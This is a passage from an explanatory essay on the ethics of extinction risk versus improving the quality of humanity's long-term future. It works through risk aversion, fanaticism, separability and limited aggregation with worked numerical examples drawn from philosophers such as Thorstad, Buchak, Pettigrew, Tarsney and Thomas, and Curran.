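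He and Trammell do give some reasons for optimism. Suppose each doubling of the resources spent on a typical problem solves a tenth of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress, and they think few problems that seem tractable at all are worse than that. They were once very sceptical about work to prevent an AI takeover, but it became tractable after years of basic research. People could also start on small versions of other problems. For example, rules for mining asteroids may set precedents for distant galaxies. The AI example is encouraging, but it is a single success, and people easily forget fields that never became tractable.

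### A week of debate

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, held a week of debate on this trade-off. According to the forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, users marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed that an additional person or dollar would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The organiser's wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image, without a written tally.

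The vote would be hard to interpret in any case, because the organisers defined "our" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. If AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation, that would not count as "our" extinction. MacAskill pointed out that most work on AI safety would therefore count as improving futures in which "we" survive. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* thought the definition was so far from the ordinary meaning that they ignored it and voted for reducing extinction.

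Many voters who favoured work on extinction accepted that the quality of the future might matter more, but doubted that anyone could improve it predictably. Others said that almost every moral view supports preventing extinction, while each plan for a better future appeals to fewer of them. One voter observed that ideals for the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. Some people on the other side expected survival to bring enormous suffering, and others thought that enough powerful people already worried about extinction.

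Someone also questioned whether the quality of the future is neglected, since environmentalists, libertarians and nearly every other political movement are trying to improve it. The reply was that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past fifty years. That is a fair answer for the ownership of galaxies, but a weaker one for concentrated political power, which people have opposed for centuries. However, MacAskill and Trammell note that very few of those people work on the danger of AI-enabled military coups.

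The forum user jackva objected that few projects predictably affect only survival or only quality, and that a public debate about trading one against the other could alienate potential allies. A post from the week similarly argued that projects that improve both the chance of survival and the quality of the future have more leverage than those that improve only the quality. Careful driving has a similar double benefit, since it reduces the risk of both death and serious injury.

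The model can represent such projects. If one raised *S* from 80% to 81% and *F* from 10% to 11%, expected value would rise by 0.0091. The change in *S* alone would add 0.001 and the change in *F* alone 0.008, so most of the benefit would come from improving the quality of the future, even if the people involved thought of their work as preventing a disaster.

### Disappointing futures

In *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, Michael Dickens (2020) tried to put numbers on the question. In a disappointing future, civilisation avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but falls far short of its potential. For example, poverty might end and people might become somewhat happier, but nobody would settle another planet and wild animals would go on suffering. Dickens says that if society has improved mainly through trades that benefit both sides, it may never do much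 for animals or for people who don't yet exist, because they have nothing to trade.

Dickens considers three equally likely outcomes: humanity dies out, stays on Earth, or fills the galaxy, which he takes to be a trillion times as good as staying on Earth. He concludes that preventing humanity from staying on Earth is a trillion times better than preventing extinction. This follows only because he assumes that humanity would always stay on Earth if saved from extinction, but would always fill the galaxy if prevented from staying on Earth. If humanity, once saved from extinction, instead had the same even chance of either outcome as it does when it survives anyway, preventing extinction would be half as valuable as preventing it from staying on Earth. Multiplying *S* by *F* gives the same answer, since *S* is 2/3, *F* is about 1/2, and the ratio of scale is 2.

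Dickens also surveyed a Facebook group of effective altruists and got twelve answers. On average, they gave humanity a 19% chance of achieving its potential and a 39% chance of a disappointing future, which leaves 42% for existential catastrophe. On every question, at least one person answered 0.1% or less and another 90% or more, so the averages show little more than that these people didn't dismiss disappointing futures. Dickens's own estimates were a one-in-fifty chance that civilisation achieves its potential, a two-in-five chance that a disappointing future is more likely than a catastrophe, and a one-in-three chance that additional work on disappointing futures does more good.

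He was more doubtful about the work than about the size of the problem. If people in the future want a better world and can't get one, it is unclear why people today would succeed. They might if civilisation becomes harder to steer as it grows, or if its values will soon become permanent. Otherwise, he suggested, altruists might do better to invest their money and leave the decisions to successors who will have more power.

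### One century among many

If every later century is dangerous too, surviving this one may gain humanity very little time. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows this with a model that he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity reaches the end of the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the end of the second with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

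*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. If humanity survives, this century and everything after it are worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The reduction raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so it is worth *f* × *v*. Halving the risk therefore has the same value whether it starts at 20% or at 2%, and even removing it entirely is worth only *v*, the value of one century. A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the initial risk is higher. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* if it starts at 0.2%, but 0.005*v* if it starts at 20%.

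Growth helps only a little if the risk stays high. If the *N*th century is worth *N* times the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If the *N*th century is worth *N*² times the first, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. With that faster growth and a risk of 0.2%, cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth almost 50,000 centuries.

People who think the risk is high can still value survival greatly if they expect the danger to pass. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth about 0.4 of a century, since humanity will probably die out before it reaches safety. Thorstad thinks the evidence for a short dangerous period is weak. In his later paper, *High risk, low reward*, he concludes that reducing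 existential risk may be valuable without being astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty.

His argument applies equally to lasting improvements in quality. Making every future century 1% better is worth 1% of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 0.04*v* when the risk is 20%. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of *v*/*r*, or 0.05*v*. A high risk in later centuries shrinks both figures, because either benefit lasts only as long as humanity does. This makes relieving present poverty more attractive by comparison, but it is little help in deciding whether survival or quality should come first.

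In the model, a dull but safe future could be very valuable. A civilisation half as good as ours with a risk of only 0.1% per century would be worth about 500*v*, compared with 4*v* for one that stayed as good as ours with a risk of 20%. The strong world government, which gives up only 5% of the value, would be well worth accepting if it made every later century that safe.

### The break-even chance of extinction

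Suppose people can have a flawed future for certain, or gamble on a better one and risk extinction. Let *v* now stand for the value of the whole flawed future, on the scale from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1. If the gamble leads to extinction with probability *q* and to the best feasible future otherwise, its expected value is

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0 = 1 − *q*.

The gamble and the flawed future are equally good when 1 − *q* = *v*, so the break-even chance of extinction is 1 − *v*.

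The future a society could gain by taking the risk is usually worse than the best feasible one. If it is worth *w*, the break-even chance of extinction is 1 − *v*/*w*. A society that expected a future worth 0.1 could accept a 20% chance of extinction to reach one worth 0.125, which is MacAskill's comparison in reverse. This chance depends only on the ratio of the two values, so people who agree that one future is a quarter better than the other don't need to agree on how far both fall short of the best.

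Many people will think it reckless to accept a 20% risk for such a modest improvement. They could deny that the second future is a quarter better, or accept that it is and reject expected value as a guide to risk.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory for people who take the second course. They start from the worst outcome a gamble could have and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*) that depends on the probability *p* of doing at least that well. (This function has nothing to do with Thorstad's *r*.) If a gamble yields *H* with probability *p* and the lower value *L* otherwise, its risk-weighted value is

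*L* + *r*(*p*) × (*H* − *L*).

When *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected value. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², so an improvement with probability one half counts for only a quarter of its size.

In a gamble between extinction and the best feasible future, the risk-weighted value is (1 − *q*)², and the break-even chance of extinction falls from 1 − *v* to 1 − √*v*.

| Value of the certain future | Break-even chance of extinction, expected value | Break-even chance of extinction, *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
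|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.92 | 8% | 4% |

The ambitious policy described at the beginning has a 60% chance of the best feasible future, so its value is now 0.6² = 0.36, less than the 0.5 for *Half Wasted*. This ranking doesn't depend on assuming that the second ten billion galaxies would add little to the value of the first.

Weighting for risk aversion requires a measure of value that doesn't depend on gambles. Forethought's scale defines a future's value by the gamble that is exactly as good, so its numbers would already include a cautious person's dislike of risk, and weighting them again would count it twice. In the table, 0.5 therefore has to mean something like half as much good.

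Buchak's theory also violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that mixing the same third possibility into two prospects must not reverse their order. Suppose a coin will be tossed tomorrow. If it lands heads, humanity gets the best feasible future whatever anyone chooses. If it lands tails, a government chooses between *Half Wasted* and the ambitious policy. Before the toss, planning to take *Half Wasted* is worth 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. Planning to take the ambitious policy gives an 80% chance of the best feasible future overall, worth 0.8² = 0.64. The government should therefore plan to take the ambitious policy, even though it will prefer *Half Wasted* if the coin lands tails.

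Defenders of the theory can reply that risk should be judged over a whole plan, and that the government should choose the best plan and keep to it. But the government would then have to take a gamble that it now considers worse than the alternative, because a coin could have landed the other way.

### When caution favours extinction

So far, extinction has been the worst possible outcome, so caution has favoured survival. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers what happens when survival could turn out worse than extinction. Suppose that humanity's survival has an 80% chance of leading to a future worth +10 and a 20% chance of leading to a miserable one worth −20. Its expected value is

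0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = +4,

which is better than extinction at 0. With the weighting *r*(*p*) = *p*², the calculation starts from −20 and adds the improvement of 30, weighted by 0.8²:

−20 + 0.64 × 30 = −0.8.

The cautious person prefers extinction. Survival would need about an 82% chance of going well to break even, compared with 67% on expected value.

Pettigrew argues that anyone who is averse to risk in this way, or who thinks morality requires such caution, would do better to work towards extinction than towards long-term survival. Efforts to secure a long and happy future also make a long and miserable one more likely, even if by less. He expects many readers to find this conclusion troubling.

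The example doesn't quite establish a conclusion about efforts, because it compares certain survival with certain extinction, and nobody can bring about either. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. The chances are then 64% for the good future, 20% for extinction and 16% for the miserable one. The risk-weighted value is

−20 + 0.84² × 20 + 0.64² × 10 ≈ −1.79.

If people raised the chance of survival to 81%, the risk-weighted value would improve to about −1.76. The cautious person would most like extinction to be certain, yet still has reason to make it slightly less likely, because a small additional risk of extinction reduces the chance of a good future more than the chance of a miserable one. With these numbers, small reductions in extinction risk do harm only if humanity's chance of survival is below about 56%. If the miserable future were worth −35, however, a small increase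 in the chance of survival from 80% would make things worse on the risk-weighted view, even though survival would still have an expected value of +1. So Pettigrew's conclusion can also hold for efforts to change the chance of survival, but caution alone isn't enough to support it, and it needs gloomier assumptions.

Risk aversion also gives people a strong reason to improve the future instead of ending it. Reducing the chance of misery from 20% to 10% would raise the expected value of survival by 3, from 4 to 7, but it would raise the risk-weighted value by 5.1, from −0.8 to 4.3. This answers Pettigrew only if people can make misery less likely.

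Another reply is that people who survive can wait and see. If they could recognise a miserable future in time and peacefully end their civilisation, survival would have an 80% chance of +10 and a 20% chance of 0, giving a risk-weighted value of +6.4. This reply works only if the people able to end the civilisation would want to. A miserable future is likely to have rulers who don't care about the victims, or who profit from their suffering.

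One can also accept that extinction is better on the risk-weighted view but deny that anyone may act on this. People may be as cautious as they like with their own lives, but most would not accept a stranger's dislike of risk as a reason to let them die. The same objection applies when someone who loves risk gambles with other people's survival for a better future.

### Ignoring very small chances

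Expected value can also seem to give too much weight to possibilities that will almost certainly never happen. On a linear view, a gamble with a one in 10²¹ chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, would be at least ten times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that, however good a guaranteed outcome is and however small the probability of winning a gamble, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

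MacAskill's case for quality doesn't have to be fanatical, because an *F* of 10% could come from a one-in-ten chance of a near-best future, which is not a tiny probability. But any one person's work usually has only a tiny effect on humanity's future, whether they work on survival or on quality.

The simplest solution is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000 because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which men of that age don't worry about. A threshold like this rules out the gamble above, as well as the argument that a one in 10²² chance of a universe full of torment could make survival worse than extinction.

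But small chances can add up. Suppose there are a thousand ways for humanity to die out this century, each with a probability of one in 100,000. Together they pose a risk of about 1%, yet someone who checks them one at a time against Buffon's threshold will conclude that humanity is perfectly safe. A more careful rule is to rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends of the list, so that dividing the outcomes more finely makes no difference.

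Even the careful rule causes trouble when many people act separately. If ten million people could each lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they could lower it by one percentage point. But each of them, looking only at their own effect, could decide it wasn't worth any effort.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that the difficulty is not only in choosing a threshold. Suppose a good future is certain, and someone offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of a future ten times as good, with extinction otherwise. If that seems worth accepting, they offer another exchange that cuts the remaining chance by a thousandth and makes the future ten times better again. Each exchange gives up very little probability for a tenfold gain. But after 10,000 exchanges, the chance of anything good is about one in 22,000, and after 50,000 it is less than one in 10²¹.

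Someone who accepts every exchange, and thinks that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement, ends up with the fanatical gamble. To avoid this, they have to refuse an exchange at some point. With Buffon's threshold, they would refuse exchange 9,206, where the chance falls from just above one in 10,000 to just below it. They would have accepted the almost identical exchange before it, but would now refuse even the largest prize for a minute loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that refuse such exchanges timid. A theory with a ceiling on value is also timid, because near the ceiling even a vast improvement is worth almost nothing.

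The remaining option is to accept every exchange but deny that the last gamble is better than the first future. "Better than" would then no longer be transitive, and it would be unclear which gamble to choose. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has at least one of these faults. The fact that expected value can be fanatical is therefore not a decisive objection to it, though people who would rather be timid about tiny chances than risk a good future on them have a coherent reason to hold a bounded view.

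### Ceilings on the risk of extinction

A threshold can also forbid any option whose chance of extinction is too high. A government might refuse every policy with a risk above 1%, however good the future it could lead to. If these policies would lead to the best feasible future when extinction is avoided, refusing all of them maximises expected value only if the certain alternative is worth at least 0.99. A government that always applied the 1% limit would reject a 98% chance of the best feasible future in favour of a certain future worth 0.01.

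Anyone setting a ceiling on extinction risk also has to specify whether it applies to a single decision or to a period such as a century. If people make 10,000 decisions that each carry a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction, humanity has about a 63% chance of dying out. If the risk stays at a ceiling of 1% per century, humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred centuries. In Thorstad's model, a constant risk of 1% per century makes the future worth 99 centuries, and lowering the risk to 0.1% makes it worth 999.

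There may also be times when every option breaks the rule. If doing nothing carries a risk of 5% and the safest policy carries 3%, a ceiling of 1% rules out both. The government could instead choose the option with the lowest risk, but it would then have to accept a permanently miserable future if that cut the risk from 3% to 2.9%.

A ceiling on risk makes more sense as a limit on what people may do to one another than as a measure of how good the outcomes are. Everyone now alive bears the risk, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. A company that exposed eight billion people to a 2% chance of death would wrong them even if the expected value were excellent. This justification applies mainly to people who create a new danger. It gives much less reason to forbid a risky attempt to escape an existing danger, and it is little help in choosing between a flawed future and a better one when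 the risk of pursuing either is below the ceiling.

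## What can be left out of the comparison

Anyone comparing a flawed future with extinction has to ignore most facts about the universe. It seems safe to ignore lives that ended long ago, disasters no policy can prevent, ideal futures nobody can reach, and trivial benefits when lives are at stake. But each omission depends on a principle, and some of the views already discussed violate these principles in ways that change how much extinction risk is worth taking.

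### Lives that no choice affects

Let X be the people who would exist only under one option, Y the people who would exist only under another, and Z everyone who exists either way, such as the ancient Egyptians. An account of value is separable if X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X alone is better than Y alone. Totalism is separable because Z adds the same amount to both sums. Average views are not separable, because whether a new life raises the average depends on how everyone else fares.

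A ceiling on total value is a less obvious case. More good is always better on such a view, so Z can't change which of two certain futures is better. But it can change how much better, and therefore which gambles are worth taking. Take the bounded function *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*), and suppose a flawed future contains 3 units of good and a better one contains 6. If there is nothing else in the universe, they are worth 0.75 and about 0.857, so the better future beats extinction by only 1.14 times as much as the flawed one does. Now add 1,000 units of good in distant civilisations that humans can never affect. The ratio becomes

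[*f*(1,006) − *f*(1,000)] / [*f*(1,003) − *f*(1,000)] ≈ 1.99,

which is close to the linear answer of 2.

| Good elsewhere | Advantage over extinction, 6 units relative to 3 | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 1.14 | 12.5% |
| 10 units | 1.65 | 39.3% |
| 100 units | 1.94 | 48.6% |
| 1,000 units | 1.99 | 49.9% |

The last column gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for a chance at the better future, rather than taking the flawed one for certain. On this view, a government should refuse a 30% risk if the universe is otherwise empty, but accept it if astronomers detect enough flourishing aliens, even though the two civilisations could never help or harm each other. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it absurd that ancient or alien lives should matter to what people do today.

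Greaves measures humanity's future by what extinction would take away, which leaves out the pleasures of uncontacted aliens. But on a bounded view, those pleasures still matter, because the size of the loss depends on how much good there is elsewhere.

Average views have a similar problem, and here the unaffected lives can determine whether survival is better than extinction. Suppose 10 billion people are alive with a welfare of 1, and a flawed future would add 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 0.5. If nobody else ever lived, survival would lower the average from 1 to about 0.5, so extinction would be better. If there have also been 10²⁰ animals with an average welfare of 0, survival raises the average and is better. If there are 10²⁰ aliens with a welfare of 2, survival lowers the average and is worse.

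Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that there is a pattern behind such reversals. If Z has an average welfare of *c*, adding a population X changes the overall average by

(total welfare of X − *c* × size of X) / (size of X + size of Z).

When Z is enormous, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the numerator decides the ranking. The numerator is what a critical-level view would calculate with its critical level at *c*. In a large enough world, then, someone who cares about the average should make the same choices as a critical-level theorist, whose view is separable. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for variable-value views and for several egalitarian ones. (Their theorems don't cover a ceiling on the total, but the table shows the same kind of convergence.)

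How large the world has to be depends on the choice. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. That is several times the 10¹⁷ people who would live if the population stayed at about 10 billion for the next billion years. If all vertebrates count, the figure is at least 5 × 10²⁰. A civilisation that settled space could contain far more people, perhaps 10⁵². But the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part humans could reach, so if civilisations arise in many places, humans can't influence most of them. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about alien civilisations than about animals.

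These lives can make an enormous difference. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-half chance of happening and would prevent 10¹⁷ future people from living with a welfare of 2 each. The 10 billion people alive now have a welfare of 1 each and can sacrifice some of it to make the catastrophe less likely. On an average view with no background population, lowering the risk by one in 100 million justifies a sacrifice of only 0.00000002 units per person. With 10¹³ background lives at an average welfare of 0, it justifies 0.00004 units. With 10²⁰, it justifies 0.2 units, a fifth of each person's welfare, which is the same sacrifice that a critical-level view justifies. The figure of 10¹³ comes from counting only past mammals and weighting each in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons.

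A defender of the average might avoid all this by counting only people whom present choices could affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that if two generations do this, they can end up with a result that both consider worse than another they could have had. Suppose the first generation can create one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before the second generation chooses, or one with a welfare of −1, who will still be alive. The second generation can then create three people with a welfare of 5 or one with a welfare of 6. If the earlier person is dead, it will create the one, for an average of 6. If the earlier person is alive, it will create the three, for an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. The first generation foresees this and creates the person at −1, since it expects an average of 3.5 from that choice and 3 from the other. But both generations would have preferred a person at 0 followed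 by three people at 5, which averages 3.75 from the first generation's point of view and 5 from the second's.

Views that aren't separable are also open to manipulation. Suppose everyone in the Milky Way cares about average welfare, while everyone in Andromeda is a totalist. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of tiny animals with bland lives and send proof. The average would then be close to 0, and people in the Milky Way would have to act like totalists. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a serious objection, since nearly everyone is open to some form of exploitation.

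There are still serious reasons to reject separability. Anyone who cares about equality will think that the value of adding a person depends on how well others live. Separable views that add up a number for each life also imply the repugnant conclusion, unless they set a positive critical level. If they do, they imply that for any population in torment there is a worse one in which every life is worth living. Average and variable-value views avoid both conclusions, but Tarsney and Thomas show that they have very similar implications in large worlds. Depending on who else exists, they can favour adding a vast population with drab lives over one with superb lives, or adding people in torment over adding a larger number whose lives are barely worth living.

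Convergence is not guaranteed, either. One egalitarian view ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person's welfare slightly less weight than that of the person before. Suppose the weight falls by 1% with each rank. Adding someone with a welfare of 99.9 then improves a world of 100 people who each have a welfare of 100, but makes a world of 1,000 such people worse. In some large worlds, no number of even better lives could make up for adding that one excellent life, which Tarsney and Thomas say "seems crazy to us".

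### Disasters that happen whatever people do

People may be unable to affect some possible worlds as well as some distant places. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an unstoppable disaster will soon end humanity. Someone choosing between the cautious policy, which leads to *Half Wasted*, and the ambitious one might wonder whether this chance should make them bolder or more careful. On expected value, it should do neither. If *p*ₛ is the probability of a scenario *s*, the difference between options A and B is

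the sum over all scenarios of *p*ₛ × [*V*(A in *s*) − *V*(B in *s*)].

If A and B have the same outcome in a scenario, the difference in their value there is zero, so the scenario can be left out of the comparison. Without the unstoppable disaster, the ambitious policy was better by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A 40% chance of the disaster, in which both policies are worth 0, lowers their expected values to 0.36 and 0.3. The ambitious policy's advantage shrinks to 0.06, but it remains better unless the disaster is certain.

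The outcomes have to be the same in every respect that matters. If the ambitious policy makes life harder for people now, that hardship counts against it even in the worlds where humanity is doomed.

People who follow other rules can't always ignore doomed worlds. Someone who treats any chance below one in 10,000 as zero would pursue a plan with a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of success. If they learn of a 40% chance that humanity is doomed anyway, the plan's chance of success falls to 0.9 in 10,000, so they should give it up.

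Aversion to risk can have a more surprising effect. Take a cautious person who weights each possible improvement by the square of its probability. They are comparing humanity's survival with a peaceful end like *Last Generation*. Survival has an 85% chance of leading to a future worth +10 and a 15% chance of leading to a miserable one worth −20, while extinction is worth 0. The good future gets a weight of 0.85² ≈ 0.72 and the miserable one gets the remaining 0.28, so survival is worth about

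0.7225 × 10 − 0.2775 × 20 ≈ +1.7.

The cautious person therefore prefers survival. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that humanity will soon die out peacefully whatever anyone chooses. If people choose survival, the good future has a probability of 59.5% and the miserable one 10.5%. The weight of the good future falls by half, to 0.354, but the weight of the miserable one falls only from 0.2775 to 0.199. Choosing survival is now worth

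0.354 × 10 − 0.199 × 20 ≈ −0.4,

so the cautious person prefers to end humanity, because it might have ended anyway. The preference reverses once the chance of doom exceeds about 22%. On expected value, survival is better throughout.

This is hard to accept, because nothing the cautious person could learn about the disaster would give them a reason to prefer extinction. If they learned that humanity was doomed, their choice would make no difference, and if they learned that it wasn't, they would want humanity to survive. A defender of risk aversion has to insist that how well a plan guards against bad outcomes depends on every possible outcome, including those the plan can't change. That seems reasonable for an investor, whose shares and savings together determine whether they can pay the rent. It is less convincing here, because a world in which humanity dies out peacefully neither helps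 nor hurts the victims in a miserable one.

However, doomed worlds don't always affect a cautious person's choice. With the same squared weighting, *Half Wasted* beats the ambitious policy by 0.5 to 0.36, and a 40% chance of unavoidable extinction multiplies both figures by 0.36, so their order stays the same. The reversal requires a possible future worse than extinction, which puts the doomed worlds in the middle of the range of outcomes instead of at the bottom.

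### Options that nobody will take

The independence of irrelevant alternatives is the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether some other option is available. For example, someone who prefers soup to salad should not switch to salad on hearing that the kitchen also has fish.

Rules that define "good enough" relative to the best available option violate this principle. Suppose a future counts as acceptable if it is worth at least half as much as the best one available. A future worth 40 passes when the best is worth 60, because the threshold is 30. If an option worth 100 becomes available, the threshold rises to 50 and the same future fails. It then falls into the same category as extinction, although nothing about it has changed.

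The change can also alter what people choose. Suppose a steady policy has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 40, a bold policy has a 50% chance of leading to one worth 60, and failure means extinction in both cases. A government that maximises the chance of an acceptable future will choose the steady policy. Then an adviser proposes a third policy, with a 5% chance of a future worth 100 and a 95% chance of extinction. This raises the threshold for an acceptable future to 50, which the steady policy cannot reach, so the government switches to the bold policy. The government now accepts a 50% risk of extinction instead of 10% because of a proposal it rejected. The three policies have expected values of 36, 30 and 5, regardless of which are available.

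Measuring futures as fractions of the best one is harmless by itself. If the value of the best option rises from 60 to 100, a future worth 40 falls from 0.67 to 0.4 and one worth 60 falls from 1 to 0.6, but the ratio between them stays the same. Using fractions causes problems when people compare them with a fixed threshold or average them over several moral views.

For example, suppose someone finds two moral views equally plausible and scores each option on each view as a fraction of the best available one. Future S is worth 40 on the first view and 50 on the second, while future T is worth 60 and 35. S scores 0.67 + 1 = 1.67 and T scores 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, so T wins. Adding a third future, worth 100 on the first view and nothing on the second, changes the result. S now scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, T scores 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and the new future scores 1 + 0 = 1, so S wins.

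Rejected options matter in some cases. Officials who settle for a future worth 40 do something wrong if they could have had one worth 100 with no more effort, but not if 40 was the best they could do, however much better an ideal future would have been. A new option can also bring information. For example, an offer of a treaty may reveal that a rival power is less hostile than people thought, which makes other plans more promising too. But blame depends on what else the officials could have done, and doesn't make the future worth 40 any closer in value to extinction.

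Moral theories based on complaints are a harder case for the principle. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, explains that on these theories a person has a complaint about an option if they would be better off under another available option. Complaints therefore depend by definition on the alternatives. Suppose that people should choose the option under which the greatest complaint is smallest, and that people who never exist have no complaints. The table shows the welfare of one person alive now and one who will be born later if humanity survives.

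| | Person alive now | Person born later |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | never exists |
| Flawed future | 50 | 40 |
| Costly ideal | −40 | 100 |

If the only options are extinction and the flawed future, the flawed future is clearly right. Nobody has a complaint against it, while the person alive now has a complaint of 50 against extinction. If the costly ideal is also an option, the person born later has a complaint of 60 against the flawed future, because they could have had 100, and the person alive now has a complaint of 90 against the costly ideal. The greatest complaint against extinction is still only 50, so extinction is now the best option under the rule.

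It would be bizarre to end humanity because someone had thought of a better future that was too burdensome to pursue. A complaint theorist could reply that nobody has a valid complaint about missing out on an option that would have been wrong to choose. This removes the complaint of 60, and the flawed future is again preferable to extinction. But the complaints were supposed to determine which options are wrong, and the theorist now has to decide that before counting them.

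### Small losses to many people

Expected value adds up every gain and loss, however small. Many philosophers think this is a mistake when far more is at stake for some people than for others. Under Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, as described in Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), some gains and losses are too small to affect a decision when other people stand to lose much more. In Curran's example, a bystander can stop a driverless train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but stopping it will make all the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are.

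We should sometimes add up people's claims. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) says that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, fits both judgments. Under this principle, we ignore any claim that is much weaker than the strongest claim on the other side, then choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of the remaining claims. Mann (2026) writes that a claim against a headache is so much weaker than a claim against premature death that it is "irrelevant to it".

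Voorhoeve explains where the line falls by what people may refuse to give up for one another. You may refuse to spend the rest of your life bedridden to save a stranger, so a claim against being bedridden is relevant to a claim against death. A claim against a headache isn't relevant, because you would have to bear a headache to save a stranger. Kamm also defends such limits, arguing that weighing trifles against a person's life disrespects that person.

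Whether lost value in distant galaxies can outweigh the deaths of everyone alive depends on how the loss is divided. Suppose people can save all eight billion lives, each worth 100 units to the person who would lose it, only by making the future 10¹⁵ units worse. If 10¹⁵ future people would each lose one unit, their claims are probably too weak to count, and people should save the eight billion. If 10¹³ future people would each lose 100 units, each has as much at stake as someone who would die now, and together they have over a thousand times as much at stake as the eight billion. The distance of the galaxies doesn't matter in either case, and a totalist sees no difference between the two.

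In *Half Wasted*, the lost value may not be a loss to anybody. If the wasteful rulers leave their ten billion galaxies empty, the people who could have lived there never exist, and on most theories of this kind they have no claims. Eight billion people would then have claims against risking extinction to fill those galaxies, and nobody would have a competing claim. This result follows from giving no claims to people who never exist, and would hold even if the theory added up claims without limit.

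Limited aggregation also conflicts with the other principles for leaving things out. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. One option satisfies a single claim of 50, and another satisfies twenty claims of 5, which are just relevant and add up to 100, so the second option wins. Now add to each side a claim of 100 from a person who will die without help. The claims of 5 are no longer relevant, so the first option wins by 150 to 100, although the two additions are equal and ought to cancel. In *The relevance view*, Mann reports Tomlin's objection that the view violates plausible requirements of consistency, but defends the view.

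The view can also produce circular priorities. Enough claims against being bedridden can outweigh a claim against death, and enough claims against a year of pain may outweigh those claims against being bedridden. But a year of pain may be too slight to be relevant to death, in which case saving the one life takes priority over preventing any number of painful years. Whether people should save the life or help the bedridden could then depend on whether they can also prevent the painful years. This circularity is less damaging for a theory about what people owe one another than for a ranking of outcomes. Curran's argument concerns only what people owe one another, so she can accept that letting the man on the track die would be better in total and still hold that the bystander must save him.

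### Tiny chances of saving many people

Curran applies these limits to work on the long-term future, where the benefits to each person are usually small because they are so uncertain. In her main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can pay either for a treatment that is almost certain to save ten dying patients or for research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all, and his donation to the research would halve that risk. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

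If Arthur looks at each person's prospects, the patients have much stronger claims. Each of them will die without his help, while each citizen would gain only a five in ten million chance of escaping death. Curran thinks a claim as weak as each citizen's is irrelevant. If a child were choking on the other side of a road, it would be wrong to refuse to cross because of a tiny risk that a car would appear and kill you.

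Arthur could look at what will happen to people instead of at their prospects. If each citizen faced a separate risk, he could be confident that about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it, whoever they turned out to be, and he could use this to justify his choice to the patients. But the catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody. The research is almost certain to save no one, so he can't tell the patients that he let them die because he expected to save 50 others. Although 100 million people could die, Curran discounts each person's claim by how unlikely the research is to save them, which makes each claim too weak to compete with the patients' claims.

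Arthur might decide which claims are relevant before discounting them. A claim against death is relevant to another claim against death, so all 100 million would count, and the research would take priority. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path over an island with a single inhabitant. The path would save many passengers time but expose the islander to a tiny risk of being hit by a falling plane. On Arthur's method, the islander's claim against death would make the passengers' convenience irrelevant, so the flights could never go ahead, however small the risk.

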